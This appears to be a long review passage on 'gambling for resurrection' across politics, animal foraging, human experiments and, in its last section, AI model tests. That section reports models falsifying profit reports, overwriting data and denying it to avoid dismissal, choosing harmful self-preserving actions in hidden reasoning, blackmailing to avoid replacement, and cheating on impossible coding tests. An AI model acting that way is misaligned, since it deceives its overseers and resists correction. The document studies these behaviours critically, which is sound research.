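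Chiozza and Goemans argued in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011) that the risk of losing office makes conflict less likely when leaders expect a regular removal, which they can survive safely, and more likely when they expect a forcible one. Leaders who expect to be forced out have little to lose from conflict and much to gain, while the reverse is true of those who expect a regular removal. Chiozza and Goemans tested this on more than 80 years of international conflict and on the history of Central American leaders from 1848 to 1918.

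The table of leaders' fates would lead us to expect this pattern. A leader whom voters are about to remove still has his private life to protect, whereas one who fears a coup may have little more to lose. But a war can also protect a leader against a coup without being much of a gamble, because he can send disloyal officers to the front or attack a neighbour that shelters his rivals. He then fights because war is safer for him, not because he hopes for an unlikely victory. Reverse causation is possible here too, since officers may plot against a leader because he is preparing a war they think they will lose.

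### Diversionary war and Argentina in 1982

Writers on diversionary war argue that leaders start conflicts abroad to escape trouble at home. Chiozza and Goemans describe three versions of this argument. A leader might blame a foreign enemy for his own failures. A foreign threat might unite people behind him. Or he might gamble for resurrection, since he can gain from a victory even if starting the war wins him no support.

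The evidence for all of this is mixed. According to Chiozza and Goemans, scholars had named nearly every kind of government as especially prone to diversionary war, but none of these claims had found general support. Studies of American presidents disagreed about whether a crisis raises their popularity. Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders became more likely to lose office as the risk of their starting a crisis grew, the opposite of what would happen if crises rallied public support.

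Some of the disagreement may come from factors that make crises more likely in one way and less likely in another. In one set of estimates, economic growth makes leaders more secure, and secure leaders start more crises. But growth also makes a crisis less likely when security is held constant. The two effects roughly cancel out, so a researcher who measured only their sum would conclude that growth had no effect.

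Other research also suggests that leaders are more willing to fight when their hold on power is secure. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Randolph Siverson argued that leaders prefer to fight when they have enough support to survive a defeat. Kurt Gaubatz found that democracies enter more wars early in the electoral cycle, when the next election is far away.

Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in April 1982 is the usual example of diversionary war. General Leopoldo Galtieri led a military government that faced a recession, high inflation and growing protests. On 30 March, police broke up a large trade union demonstration in Buenos Aires. Three days later, Argentine troops landed on the islands, which Britain governed and Argentina had long claimed. Crowds in Argentina came out to cheer. In a 1992 study, Jack Levy and Lily Vakili attributed the invasion partly to the government's need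 to restore unity, including within the armed forces.

The political scientist Taylor Fravel disputed the diversionary account in *The Limits of Diversion* (2010). The government had begun planning an invasion months before the March demonstration, so the protest cannot have prompted the idea. It had intended to act later in the year and brought the date forward after a dispute with Britain over the island of South Georgia. Argentine leaders also did not expect Britain to send a fleet to retake the islands, which is a problem for the gambling explanation. If they thought the invasion carried little risk, they misjudged Britain's response but did not knowingly gamble.

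The weeks after the invasion fit gambling for resurrection better. A British fleet was on its way, and American mediators were trying to arrange a withdrawal. Galtieri had promised to keep the islands, so he could hardly have given them up and stayed in power. He refused to withdraw. Argentina surrendered on 14 June, and he lost office within days and later went to prison for his handling of the war. But he may have believed that Argentina could hold the islands, in which case refusing to withdraw was not a desperate choice.

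### Members of parliament who backed a riskier leader

Politicians can also gamble without going to war. In *Gambling for Re-election*, Langtry, Potrafke and colleagues (2024) studied how members of the German parliament chose their candidate for chancellor in 2021. Losing a seat by a wide margin is little worse for an MP than losing it narrowly, so the MP's payoff has a floor.

Suppose an MP expects to lose her constituency by 4 points. A safe party leader could move her result by up to 3 points in either direction. A riskier leader would lower her result by 1 point on average, but it could be up to 9 points above or below that average. If every result within each range is equally likely, she has no chance of winning with the safe leader and a 22 percent chance with the risky one. A colleague who expects to win by 4 points is certain to win with the safe leader but has only a 67 percent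 chance with the risky one. The first MP prefers the risky leader, even though he lowers her expected result, because his wider range of outcomes includes some in which she wins.

The two candidates were Armin Laschet, chairman of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), and Markus Söder, chairman of its smaller Bavarian sister party. The CDU board backed Laschet. On 12 April, 70 of the CDU's 200 MPs signed an internal letter opposing the board, and observers took the letter as support for Söder. A newspaper learned of the letter but never published the signatories' names. Langtry and colleagues obtained the names and could therefore see how MPs acted when they did not expect voters to find out.

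They regard Söder as the riskier choice. He was ahead in the polls, but he had a reputation for changing his positions, and the CDU could have fallen into turmoil if it had rejected its own chairman months before an election.

Forecasts published three days earlier gave MPs who signed, on average, an 11-percentage-point lower chance of winning their seats than MPs who did not. In the full analysis, which covers 195 MPs and controls for their ideology, background, constituency and state, an MP whose chance of re-election was 10 percentage points lower was 2.9 percentage points more likely to sign.

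Reverse causation is less of a concern than in studies of war, because the forecasts came before the letter and voters did not know who had signed. Langtry and colleagues also replaced the forecasts with each MP's winning margin in 2017, long before anyone expected this contest. MPs whose margin was 1 point smaller were 1.2 points more likely to sign. Local opinions of Söder did not explain the pattern. An analysis that used the party's local results from 1990 to predict MPs' current chances also supported a causal effect.

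The main estimate is fairly imprecise, though, and is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. The comparison with MPs who were not seeking re-election is also weaker than it first appears. Langtry and colleagues report an effect only among MPs who were running, as the theory predicts, but the estimate for the 42 who were not running was about 2.2 points, in the same direction and not much smaller. With so few MPs, that estimate could easily have arisen by chance, but so could the difference between the two groups.

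MPs in danger of losing their seats may simply have wanted Söder because he was ahead in the polls, even if they did not value his unpredictability. Langtry and colleagues argue that his popularity cannot explain why some MPs signed and others did not, because it was the same for every MP. But a popular leader is worth more to an MP in a close race than to one who will win anyway, so MPs in safe seats had less reason to abandon their chairman.

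The signatories had good reason to worry. Söder withdrew on 20 April, and the party lost the election under Laschet. Among MPs who ran again, signatories were 25 percentage points less likely than non-signatories to keep their seats.

Langtry and colleagues also cite a study by Bernecker and colleagues, which found that US governors with stronger electoral support were less likely to experiment with welfare reforms. Starting an experiment resembles starting a crisis, yet here the insecure politicians took more risk. A failed reform is unlikely to harm a governor much beyond the loss of an election he already expected to lose, whereas a failed war might do a leader more harm than losing office.

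### Safe exit as a remedy

If leaders fight on because they fear what follows defeat, one remedy is to offer them a safe way out, such as an amnesty, immunity from prosecution or a comfortable exile abroad. In the table of leaders' fates, the offer works only if it expires when the leader refuses it. A leader who expects punishment after any defeat gains 10 by fighting on. If he can count on a free private life however the war ends, he still gains 6 by fighting on, so he continues. If he can have that life only by settling now, settling is worth 40 and fighting on is worth 10, so he settles.

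An offer of exile also has to be believable. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, accepted exile in Nigeria in August 2003, while rebels were attacking his capital and an international court wanted him for war crimes in Sierra Leone. His departure helped end the war. Nigeria agreed to give him up in 2006, and the court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison. Other leaders with similar records could conclude that exile no longer protected them.

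In *The Justice Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Krcmaric argued that international prosecutions discourage leaders from committing atrocities, but give those who have already committed them a reason to stay and fight, because they have nowhere safe to go. A safe exit makes a war easier to end, but it also makes starting one less risky, as forgiveness did for Downs and Rocke's adventurous leader.

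Germany's rulers in 1917 might have had less reason to gamble if they had accepted political reform, as British leaders did. Reform would have let them give up some power without losing everything. But as Goemans and Fey note, Germany's rulers feared losing their privileges at least as much as military defeat, so they might not have wanted an exit that looked safe to an outsider. The Kaiser eventually found a safe exit in the Netherlands, where he fled in November 1918. The Dutch government refused to hand him over for trial, and he lived there until 1941.

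## Experiments with people and animals close to a survival limit

An oil company's owners may want to gamble while its lenders stop them, and a threatened chancellor may approve a gamble that he also believes is good for his country. Researchers can rarely separate these influences by studying records of what companies and leaders did. In an experiment, they can move a participant closer to elimination while keeping everything else the same, and the participant has no creditors, supervisor or career to consider. Biologists began running experiments like this on birds around 1980, and psychologists and economists later adapted them for people.

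### The energy-budget rule

A small bird in winter cannot feed at night, so by dusk it must have stored enough energy to last until morning. Suppose it can feed at either of two places that supply the same amount of food on average, but one of them varies more. The biologist David Stephens worked out in 1981 which it should choose. If m is the energy the bird can expect to have at dusk, R is the energy it needs, and σ is the standard deviation of what it finds, its chance of surviving the night is

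Φ((m − R)/σ),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. When m is below R, a larger σ improves the bird's chances. When m is above R, a larger σ reduces them.

For example, suppose the bird needs 30 units, and σ is 1 at the steady place and 4 at the variable one.

| Expected energy at dusk | Chance of survival, steady food | Chance of survival, variable food |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2% | 31% |
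| 32 | 98% | 69% |

Under the resulting energy-budget rule, an animal that would starve on the average return should choose the variable option, and any other animal should choose the steady one. A bird starves whether it misses its target by 1 unit or by 10, so its payoff has a floor. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, explain that the rule also holds when the bird can switch options during the day. But if the bird has many more nights to survive, it also benefits from having some energy left in the morning. The number of nights left therefore matters, like the number of rounds left in the survival model for AI agents.

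The first experiments supported the rule. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes a 1980 study in which Thomas Caraco and colleagues offered yellow-eyed juncos, which are small songbirds, two feeders with the same average number of seeds. One feeder always gave the same number and the other varied. The birds preferred the steady feeder when they had plenty of energy and the variable one when they were short of it. *Intersection of effort and risk* reports that juncos also preferred variable seed bins when the temperature fell. Cold weather is a useful test because it raises a bird's energy needs without taking any food away.

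### Later tests on animals

Support for the rule has weakened since then. Houston and Rosenström cite a 2013 review by Kacelnik and El Mouden, who found the predicted switch in only 10 of 35 studies. Kacelnik and El Mouden added that failures had become more common over time, even though journals probably preferred to publish successes. They also thought researchers should not have expected the early experiments to work, because the experiments assumed that the animals knew the odds, which an animal has to learn by trying each option.

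Newer experiments also gave conflicting results. In *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, well-fed lizards preferred a constant amount of food, while lizards that had gone 48 hours without food chose the variable amount more often. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided risky feeding patches when the next patch was close and became indifferent when it was far away, but did not come to prefer risk. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, mice were indifferent to risk when they had eaten and drunk and avoided it when hungry or thirsty, which is the opposite of what the rule predicts.

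Some of these failures may be due to poor tests. A hungry mouse in a laboratory may be in no danger of starving before its next meal, in which case it should be cautious under the rule. Houston and Rosenström make a similar point about the 35 studies. The "predicted" switch in those studies was whatever the experimenters expected, and the experimenters may have misjudged the conditions the animal evolved for.

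Animals' behaviour after a loss is harder to explain away. If a bird that is short of energy tries the variable option and finds nothing, it is even shorter of energy and has more reason to try again. Houston and Rosenström show that the rule never predicts that an animal will leave the variable option after a bad result. Yet rats and monkeys often stay with an option that has just rewarded them and leave one that has not. They seem to be learning which option is better, largely regardless of how close they are to a limit.

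Small details of an experiment can also change how much risk an animal takes. Gorillas and orangutans preferred a gamble when researchers hid food under one of several cups. With the same odds, they were indifferent when a single cup either held food or did not. An animal's preference for a gamble is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of desperation.

### The desperation threshold

Most people never come close to starving, but they may face other sharp limits. A tenant who pays 90 percent of the rent can still lose the home. De Courson and Nettle (2021), in *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?*, built a model around a desperation threshold, which is a level of resources below which it is extremely damaging to fall. De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, give a simple version. If x is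 a person's resources relative to the threshold, their value to that person is

U(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

plus x/50 when x is above zero. The curve is nearly flat far below the threshold, steep around it, and gently rising above it. The table applies it to an even bet that wins or loses 2 units.

| Resources relative to the threshold | Value without the bet | Expected value with the bet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
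| −2 | 0.12 | 0.26 | Bets |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.78 | Refuses |
| 20 | 1.40 | 1.40 | Indifferent |

The person at −2 would still bet if the chance of winning fell to 30 percent, even though the bet would lose money on average. The person at 2 would need a chance of about 75 percent. Poverty should therefore make some people unusually cautious and others unusually bold, depending on their side of the threshold. This could explain why researchers have found both.

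In De Courson and Nettle's model, the risky choice is theft, which is the quickest way back above the threshold if it succeeds. As in the coin game, a bigger penalty does little to deter someone near the threshold, so the model predicts that desperate people will steal even when punishment is severe and likely.

### Stealing in a laboratory game

In *Desperation and inequality increase stealing*, Radkani, Holton and colleagues (2023) tested these predictions with 1,000 British and American adults in four online games. In each round, a player could cooperate for a small gain, work alone for no gain, or try to steal from the others. Points were converted to money at the end, and players facing a threshold incurred a penalty for every round they spent below it.

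In the game with the clearest results, 183 people started with 180, 190 or 200 points. Some faced a threshold at 200 points and others did not, and they played together without knowing that the groups were mixed. Anyone who tried to steal from cooperating players had an even chance of gaining 10 points or losing 15 or 30, so stealing from them lost points on average. Among players with a threshold, the odds of stealing (the chance of stealing divided by the chance of not stealing) were 3.3 times as high below 200 points as above, while the odds for the other players were the same on both sides.

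These players could recover without stealing, since someone with 190 points could get back to 200 by cooperating successfully twice. They were therefore better off than a bank that only a lucky bet can save, and many might have stolen more if they could not have recovered by cooperating.

The prediction about punishment had less support. Harsher punishment seemed to reduce stealing somewhat, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect, and Radkani and colleagues found no sign that players with a threshold responded less to it. One reason may be that the floor in this game was softer than the one in the model, so a bigger fine left these players worse off. From 190 points, a player fined 15 needed five rounds of successful cooperation to get back to 200, while a player fined 30 needed eight and could be penalized in most of them.

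Simpler experiments have mostly agreed with the model. *The desperation threshold* (Du Buisson de Courson, 2026) describes one by Mishra and Lalumière in which 115 Canadian students picked apples on a computer and earned $2 if they gathered enough to "survive the week". They chose between trees with the same average yield but different variability. The less likely the steady tree was to provide enough, the more often they chose the variable one. The review calls the effects across experiments substantial and very consistent, although several of the experiments had fewer than ten participants. It also warns that its informal search probably favoured studies that fit the model.

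### Surveys of people short of money

De Courson and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory. They surveyed 232 French and 240 British adults once a month for a year. In each survey, participants chose between a 50 percent chance of €800 and a guaranteed sum, which rose in steps from €100 to €700. For someone who needs €500 to avoid eviction, a guaranteed €400 is not enough, so the gamble is the better choice. Someone who needs €300 should take a guaranteed €300, even though the gamble is worth €400 on average.

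De Courson and colleagues classed people as risk takers if they chose the gamble more than four times out of seven, and as risk avoiders if they never chose it. Risk takers therefore preferred the gamble at least once to a guaranteed sum above €400.

| Survey answers | Risk takers | Risk avoiders |
|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 6% | 17.4% |
| Lowest 5% by income relative to unavoidable costs | 8.4% | 34.7% |
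| Lowest 5% by how secure people felt | 12% | 23.7% |

Both extremes were more common among people with the least, as the model predicts, although the increase in risk takers was statistically significant only for those who felt least secure. Caution was still more common than risk-taking. The predicted switch from caution to risk appeared only when De Courson and colleagues used feelings of security as their measure and fitted two straight lines to the data. A smooth curve did not fit significantly better than a single straight line. People may judge their own finances better than a researcher can from two figures, but someone who is panicking for another reason might report both less security and more appetite for risk. The gambles were also hypothetical.

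In *Living on the Edge*, Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues surveyed 300 people in Britain and interviewed 14 in France who had very low incomes. Most people just above the threshold put safety first. Cheating and stealing were rare, and appeared only when people were in severe hardship and had nobody to turn to. Help from family or the state may keep many poor people from reaching the point where a bad bet looks attractive.

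Studies that follow people through the month have had mixed results. Du Buisson de Courson cites one in which Americans and Japanese who depended on a monthly payment became more willing to take risks as payday approached. Another compared low-income Americans before and after payday and found no difference in risk-taking.

### Limited liability, bankruptcy and contests

Ahrens and Bosch-Rosa (2019), in *Heads we both win, tails only you lose*, gave laboratory investors limited liability. The investors took more risk, but their beliefs about the investments did not change. Some economists had suggested that bankers before the 2008 crisis deceived themselves about the dangers because they were protected from losses. The investors in the experiment seem to have understood the risk and taken it because they would not bear all the losses.

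Limited liability can also make people take more risk with other people's money. In laboratory experiments, investors risk less for someone else than for themselves when they have no stake in the result, but more when they share the gains and none of the losses. Neither finding depends on the investor being close to failure, so both are evidence of risk-shifting in general.

In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, participants took their earnings from a cash reserve that rose and fell at random, and they went bankrupt as soon as it ran out. When the most profitable policy also gave them a good chance of survival, they moved decisively towards it. When it did not, they kept more cash in reserve than was most profitable, as if survival were worth something in itself. People with this bias would be more cautious than the models predict, as long as caution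 could still save them.

Du Buisson de Courson's review includes an experiment by Deditius-Island and colleagues, who told 235 American students either that they were always ahead of an invented competitor or that they were always behind. Students who were ahead preferred a fixed reward. Men who were behind preferred a variable one, but women did not. Nobody was eliminated from the contest, so the experiment tested the wish to catch up more than the fear of elimination.

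### Loss aversion as a rival explanation

People close to ruin have usually lost money, and the loss itself might make them gamble. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more than equal gains, on its own makes people refuse even-odds bets for equal stakes. But in prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge results against a reference point, often what they started with. Someone who has fallen below that point may take a bad bet for a chance to win back the loss rather than accept it.

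The two explanations imply different predictions about which agents will gamble. Suppose two banks each have assets of 95 and debts of 100. The first bank's assets have fallen from 110, and the second's have risen from 80. The owners of both gain from a gamble because their payoff depends only on the present shortfall, but only the first bank's owners have a recent loss to recover. A third bank also has debts of 100, but its assets have fallen from 200 to 150. Its owners have lost the most, yet they have no strategic reason to gamble because they would bear the losses themselves.

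Mishra and colleagues separated the explanations in 2012 with two experiments, on 50 and 84 Canadian students. They varied whether the safer option would meet a participant's need, such as paying off an imaginary debt, and whether the instructions described the options as gains or as losses. Participants took more risk when the instructions described the options as losses, but need had a considerably larger effect.

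Radkani and colleagues had the same problem. In their first game, everyone started exactly at the threshold, so anyone below it had also lost points. They therefore ran another game with and without a threshold. Having fewer points than at the start multiplied the odds of stealing by 1.7 without a threshold and by 3.8 with one. The evidence that these increases differed was weak, and part of the increase without a threshold could reflect retaliation or habitual thieves. The evidence was much stronger in the 183-person game, where most players began below 200 without having lost any points.

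Some behaviour that researchers call gambling for resurrection may be an attempt to recover losses. Baghestanian and Massenot, in *Predictably Irrational*, found that participants in an experimental asset market took more risk after larger losses. They interpreted this as a gambling-for-resurrection motive but treated it as a behavioural bias, whereas the bank's owners gamble because it is in their financial interest. Alex Imas found in *The Realization Effect* (2016) that people take more risk after a paper loss and less once they have handed over the money. Handing it over does not change how far they are from ruin, so a theory based only on a survival limit would not predict the difference.

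### Small stakes and artificial elimination

The American players in Radkani and colleagues' study won at most $2.95, plus a fee of at least $4 that didn't depend on how they played. Doing badly meant missing out on a small bonus, with no lasting consequences. Experiments with stakes this small cannot show how people weigh bankruptcy, prison or death, or whether real fear would shift their attention from catching up to surviving, as March and Shapira argued.

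Participants also gamble with money that the experimenter has just given them, and may not mind losing it as much as their own. *Asset Integration, Risk Taking and Loss Aversion in the Laboratory* (2019) describes a procedure intended to make such a loss feel real. The experimenter usually tells participants where the threshold is and what happens below it, but the owners of a failing bank may not know whether it is insolvent, and a general may not know whether the war is lost. Du Buisson de Courson accepts that people who adjust their risks to an artificial limit may not do so in their own lives.

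Charles Holt and Susan Laury found in 2002 that people became more cautious as stakes grew, and that this effect was stronger with real money than with hypothetical sums. Surveys that use large hypothetical sums may therefore overstate how readily people would gamble when they have a great deal to lose.

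## Tests of AI models facing bankruptcy, replacement or shutdown

Researchers can ask an AI model the same question hundreds of times, with and without a threat of elimination. Most such tests measure whether a threatened model breaks rules, and few offer it a bet whose odds it could work out. The coin game from the survival model for AI agents is the closest match to the bank's choice.

### The coin game with five models

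Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave the game to five models. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The other two, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answer directly. Each model had a budget of $1 and had to choose a coin for the first round. The researchers prompted it to act as a rational player maximising expected returns. Gold is the slightly better first choice in a game of three rounds, and silver is better in a game of ten.

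| Version of the question | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Three rounds, no limit on thinking | Gold | Silver |
| Three rounds, told to answer fast | Silver | – |
| Ten rounds, no limit on thinking | Silver | Silver |

Thinking for longer made the reasoning models more likely to gamble, because the gamble was the better choice. In the three-round game, o3 pointed out that bankruptcy limits the player's loss and gave the correct value for starting with each coin. GPT-4o counted a full loss of $10 instead of applying that limit, and chose the silver coin.

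The switch to silver in the longer game is less convincing. Gemini 2.5 Pro limited the player's losses to the budget when it solved the three-round game, but counted the whole $10 loss over ten rounds. Counting losses in full makes silver worth $10 and gold $4.50 over ten rounds, but it also makes silver worth more over three rounds, at $3 to gold's $1. The model therefore reached the right answer because it ignored the limit on losses, not because it recognised that a longer game gives the player more to lose. The other two reasoning models explained their choice of silver in a sentence or two, without working out the game.

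Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe these results as qualitative and do not claim statistical significance. They published one answer per model for each version. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may solve the game more reliably. The test measures whether a model can find the best strategy for an imaginary player, so it provides little evidence about whether the model would gamble to save itself.

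### Slot machines and chasing losses

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models $100 each to play a slot machine. Each bet had a 30 percent chance of paying three times the stake and otherwise lost it, for an average loss of 10 percent of the stake. The models could stop at any time. With a fixed stake of $10, no model went bankrupt in more than 3.1 percent of its games. When models could choose any stake from $5 to $100 in each round, their bankruptcy rates ranged from 5 to 72 percent.

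Larger bets can ruin a player faster, so Lee and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of bet size from the effect of being free to choose it. They gave LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, a little more freedom in each successive version of the game.

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Stake fixed at $70 | 2% |
| Model chooses one stake, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% |
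| Model chooses again every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| Model chooses again every round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

Bankruptcy became common only when the model could choose a new stake after a loss. Part of the difference may be mechanical, since a player with $100 who loses a fixed stake of $70 cannot bet again. The model usually stopped after its first loss when the stake was fixed, but played for about 16 rounds when it could change the stake. In a separate comparison, many fixed-stake games involved no bet. However, three other models also went bankrupt more often when they could choose their stake than when it was fixed at the largest amount they could have chosen. The average difference was 7 to 45 percentage points, depending on that maximum.

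These models were chasing losses, which is different from gambling for resurrection. Suppose a player with $30 left can stop and keep it, or stake it all on a 30 percent chance of $90, which is worth $27 on average. If nothing threatens the player, stopping is the better choice. But if the player would be eliminated unless it reached $90, stopping would mean certain elimination, and the bet would give it a 30 percent chance of survival.

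A calculated gambler would also ignore how it had reached its current balance. Lee and colleagues found that after a single loss, models that could choose their stakes raised the share of their balance they staked by 58 percent on average. With fixed stakes, the share rose by 10 percent, only because the balance had shrunk. The earlier experiments on loss aversion found that people also take more risk after losses.

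In a related investment game, asking models to set their own profit targets nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19 to 36 percent. A target can encourage gambling as a survival threshold does, because falling just short counts as failure. But a player who gambled only to reach a threshold would stop on reaching it, and these models raised their targets during play in almost half the games. Counting only goals that the models stated outright, the rate was 25 to 37 percent.

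An explicit instruction to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between free and fixed stakes. This suggests that some of the betting came from poor judgement or uncertainty about the task, and so was closer to recklessness than to gambling for resurrection.

### An elimination rule in a simulated market

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the effect of adding an elimination rule to a task. A model played an investor on a simulated social media site. In each round, it read about a real event, then chose a meme to post and a community to post it in. Popular posts earned points called karma. Some of the memes were harmful, such as those that contained slurs or made false claims about public figures.

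In the high-pressure version, the model had to reach a higher karma target or leave the simulation. It also read in the prompt that it had been falling behind and was to blame for doing badly. All ten models chose harmful memes more often in this version, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. Sakib and colleagues then varied each part of the pressure separately to find out which mattered, testing three of the models on the same 33 events each time.

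| Change to the instructions | Change in harmful choices, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to pursue karma aggressively | −2.0 | −12.2 to 8.2 |
| Use threatening language alone | −3.0 | −10.1 to 3.0 |
| Raise the target from 25,000 to 50,000 karma | −1.0 | −10.2 to 8.2 |
| Add elimination for missing the higher target, in calm language | 9.2 | 1.0 to 17.3 |
| Add aggressive wording to the elimination rule | 2.0 | −7.1 to 11.1 |

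Only the elimination rule had a clear effect, raising harmful choices from 29.6 to 38.8 percent, although the size of the increase is uncertain. In an earlier comparison, adding the rule raised harmful choices by about 20 percentage points. Also telling models in that comparison that they had been losing did not increase harmful choices further, and for GPT-5.1 it reduced them. If the models had been chasing losses, a history of losing should have increased harmful choices.

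The harmful memes were also bad bets. If a meme's popularity score was b, a harmless post in a suitable community earned 6b. A harmful post earned 6b with a probability of 0.7, but moderators removed it with a probability of 0.3, which cost the model 4b. Its expected value was therefore

0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b.

Harmful memes had an average popularity score of 850, compared with 757 for the best harmless ones. At these averages, a harmful post had an expected value of 2,550 karma, compared with about 4,540 for a harmless one. A harmful post that stayed up earned 5,100, only about 12 percent more than a harmless one. That gain is small for a player that needs a large one to survive, so a model that knew the payoffs would rarely have had a strategic reason to choose a harmful meme.

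The models lacked information about the payoffs, although the prompt included a warning that moderators might remove harmful posts. They may have greatly overestimated how much offensive memes earned. If so, they could have been making the same kind of choice a desperate bank makes, but misjudging the odds.

Another test makes self-preservation a less likely explanation. Sakib and colleagues kept the pressure the same but asked the models to advise a client who was investing. If the models had chosen harmful memes to protect themselves, they should have recommended fewer of them to someone else. All three recommended more, by an average of 9 points. They may have treated elimination as part of the task and tried to avoid it for whoever was playing.

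A higher risk of removal did little to discourage harmful choices. When Sakib and colleagues raised the probability of removal from 30 to 50 percent, the rate of harmful choices under pressure went from 40.4 to 42.6 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This fits the survival model, in which an agent near its payoff floor ignores larger losses, but models without the survival pressure did not respond to the higher probability either. When they lowered the probability to 20 percent, models under pressure chose more harmful memes, so the models did sometimes respond to the risk.

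When the ten models competed in a tournament, they chose harmful memes in 63.3 percent of rounds that followed a removal and 34.5 percent of other rounds. Sakib and colleagues conclude that punishment did not deter the models. But models that often post harmful memes also have more posts removed, so they make up a larger share of the rounds that follow a removal. The two figures would therefore differ even if removal had no effect on a model's next choice.

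### A financial agent threatened with dismissal

*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a role closer to that of a bank manager. The model had to calculate a company's profits from financial files and report them to the board. It was told that consecutive losses would lead to its dismissal, and that the company might not fully monitor what it did. The files showed profits in 2020 and 2021 and losses in the next three years. Four models each did the job five times.

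| Year | Company's result | Reports with a false profit | Runs in which the model overwrote the raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Profit | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2021 | Profit | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2022 | Loss | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| 2023 | Loss | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| 2024 | Loss | 14 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The correct reports from the first two years show that the models could do the calculations. When Lu and colleagues later asked the models about the false reports, three of the four denied changing the data, even when shown the evidence.

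False reporting became more common as the losses continued and dismissal came closer. This resembles how Japanese banks lent to failing borrowers to avoid recording a loss. As with those banks, the motive is uncertain. A model might be trying to avoid dismissal or be reluctant to give its employer bad news. Comparison with the profitable years doesn't show which, because a model had nothing to hide in those years. A better comparison would give the model the same losses without the threat of dismissal.

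Lu and colleagues also wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a model had to choose between a lawful action that might lead to its shutdown and a harmful one that would help preserve it. They asked each of 20 models for a public line of thought and a hidden one, with a choice in each. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful action in 0.9 percent of its public answers and 92.7 percent of its hidden ones. Claude Opus 4.1 chose it in 1.5 percent of its public answers and 2.9 percent of its hidden ones, and refused to choose in about a third of cases.

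The gap between GPT-5-Chat's answers is hard to interpret because a prompt that asks for both a secret and a public thought may lead a model to invent a character with something to hide. The model also has to weigh its survival against harm to others without the odds or payoffs it would need to judge whether the harmful action is a good bet. The scenarios therefore provide evidence about whether models follow ethical rules under threat, but little about whether they gamble.

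### Blackmail and internal signs of desperation

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested models as email assistants at an invented company. In the best-known version, the model learned from emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Across the experiments, either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans could on its own lead models to act harmfully, and they rarely did so when neither was present. Some models may therefore have been protecting a goal as well as, or instead of, their own survival.

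Blackmail resembles gambling for resurrection in that a model that expects to be replaced may think it has little more to lose. But blackmail also harms someone else and breaks rules the model normally follows. A model might therefore refuse to blackmail but still take a lawful gamble, or blackmail without weighing its chances.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) used the same kind of scenario to study a model's internal activity. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22 percent of runs, although the released version rarely does. An internal pattern associated with desperation strengthened as the model reasoned about how little time it had left and chose blackmail, then returned to normal when the model resumed writing ordinary emails.

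In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues found such patterns by first asking Claude to write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They fed the stories back into the model, recorded its internal activity, and averaged the activity for each emotion. They then subtracted the average across all emotions to get a pattern specific to each one, and removed variation that appeared in emotionally neutral text. The pattern for desperation makes the model more likely to produce words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt".

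Anthropic tested whether these patterns influence blackmail or only appear alongside it by strengthening or weakening them while the model was working, a technique called steering. The model blackmailed more often when Anthropic strengthened the pattern for desperation, and less often when it strengthened the pattern for calm. Weakening the pattern for nervousness also increased blackmail, perhaps because the model hesitated less.

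Steering shows that the desperation pattern can influence blackmail, but not how much of the original 22 percent blackmail rate came from the threat of replacement. The pattern also affected behaviour when nothing threatened the model. In coding tests that no honest solution could pass, it grew stronger after repeated failures, and steering towards desperation made the model cheat more often. Some of the resulting reasoning looked calm and methodical, so a reader might have missed the change.

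These results offer an explanation for bad bets that does not depend on a payoff floor. Models learn from human writing, in which desperate people often take drastic action. A model might do the same in a situation that seems desperate, whether or not a gamble would improve its chances. Sofroniew and colleagues caution that the patterns do not show that a model feels anything. The patterns also track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, which may be another character's, and are not a lasting record of the model's own state.

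The pattern can appear when a resource is running out, as well as when someone makes a threat. Anthropic observed it during a long coding session, when Claude noticed that it was using up its budget of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. That budget resembles the one in the survival model, but Anthropic did not report that Claude gambled to preserve it.

Studies of other models also suggest that internal patterns can affect risky behaviour. Lu and colleagues found that models with a stronger pattern for self-preservation made more harmful choices, and that adjusting the pattern changed this behaviour. Lee and colleagues compared two small models' internal activity during bold and cautious bets, and used the difference to make the models stake more or less. Strengthening a separate pattern that predicted how aggressively the models would bet did not change their bets. A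 developer could therefore use one internal signal to detect risk-taking but need a different one to reduce it.

### Shutdown during a set of maths problems

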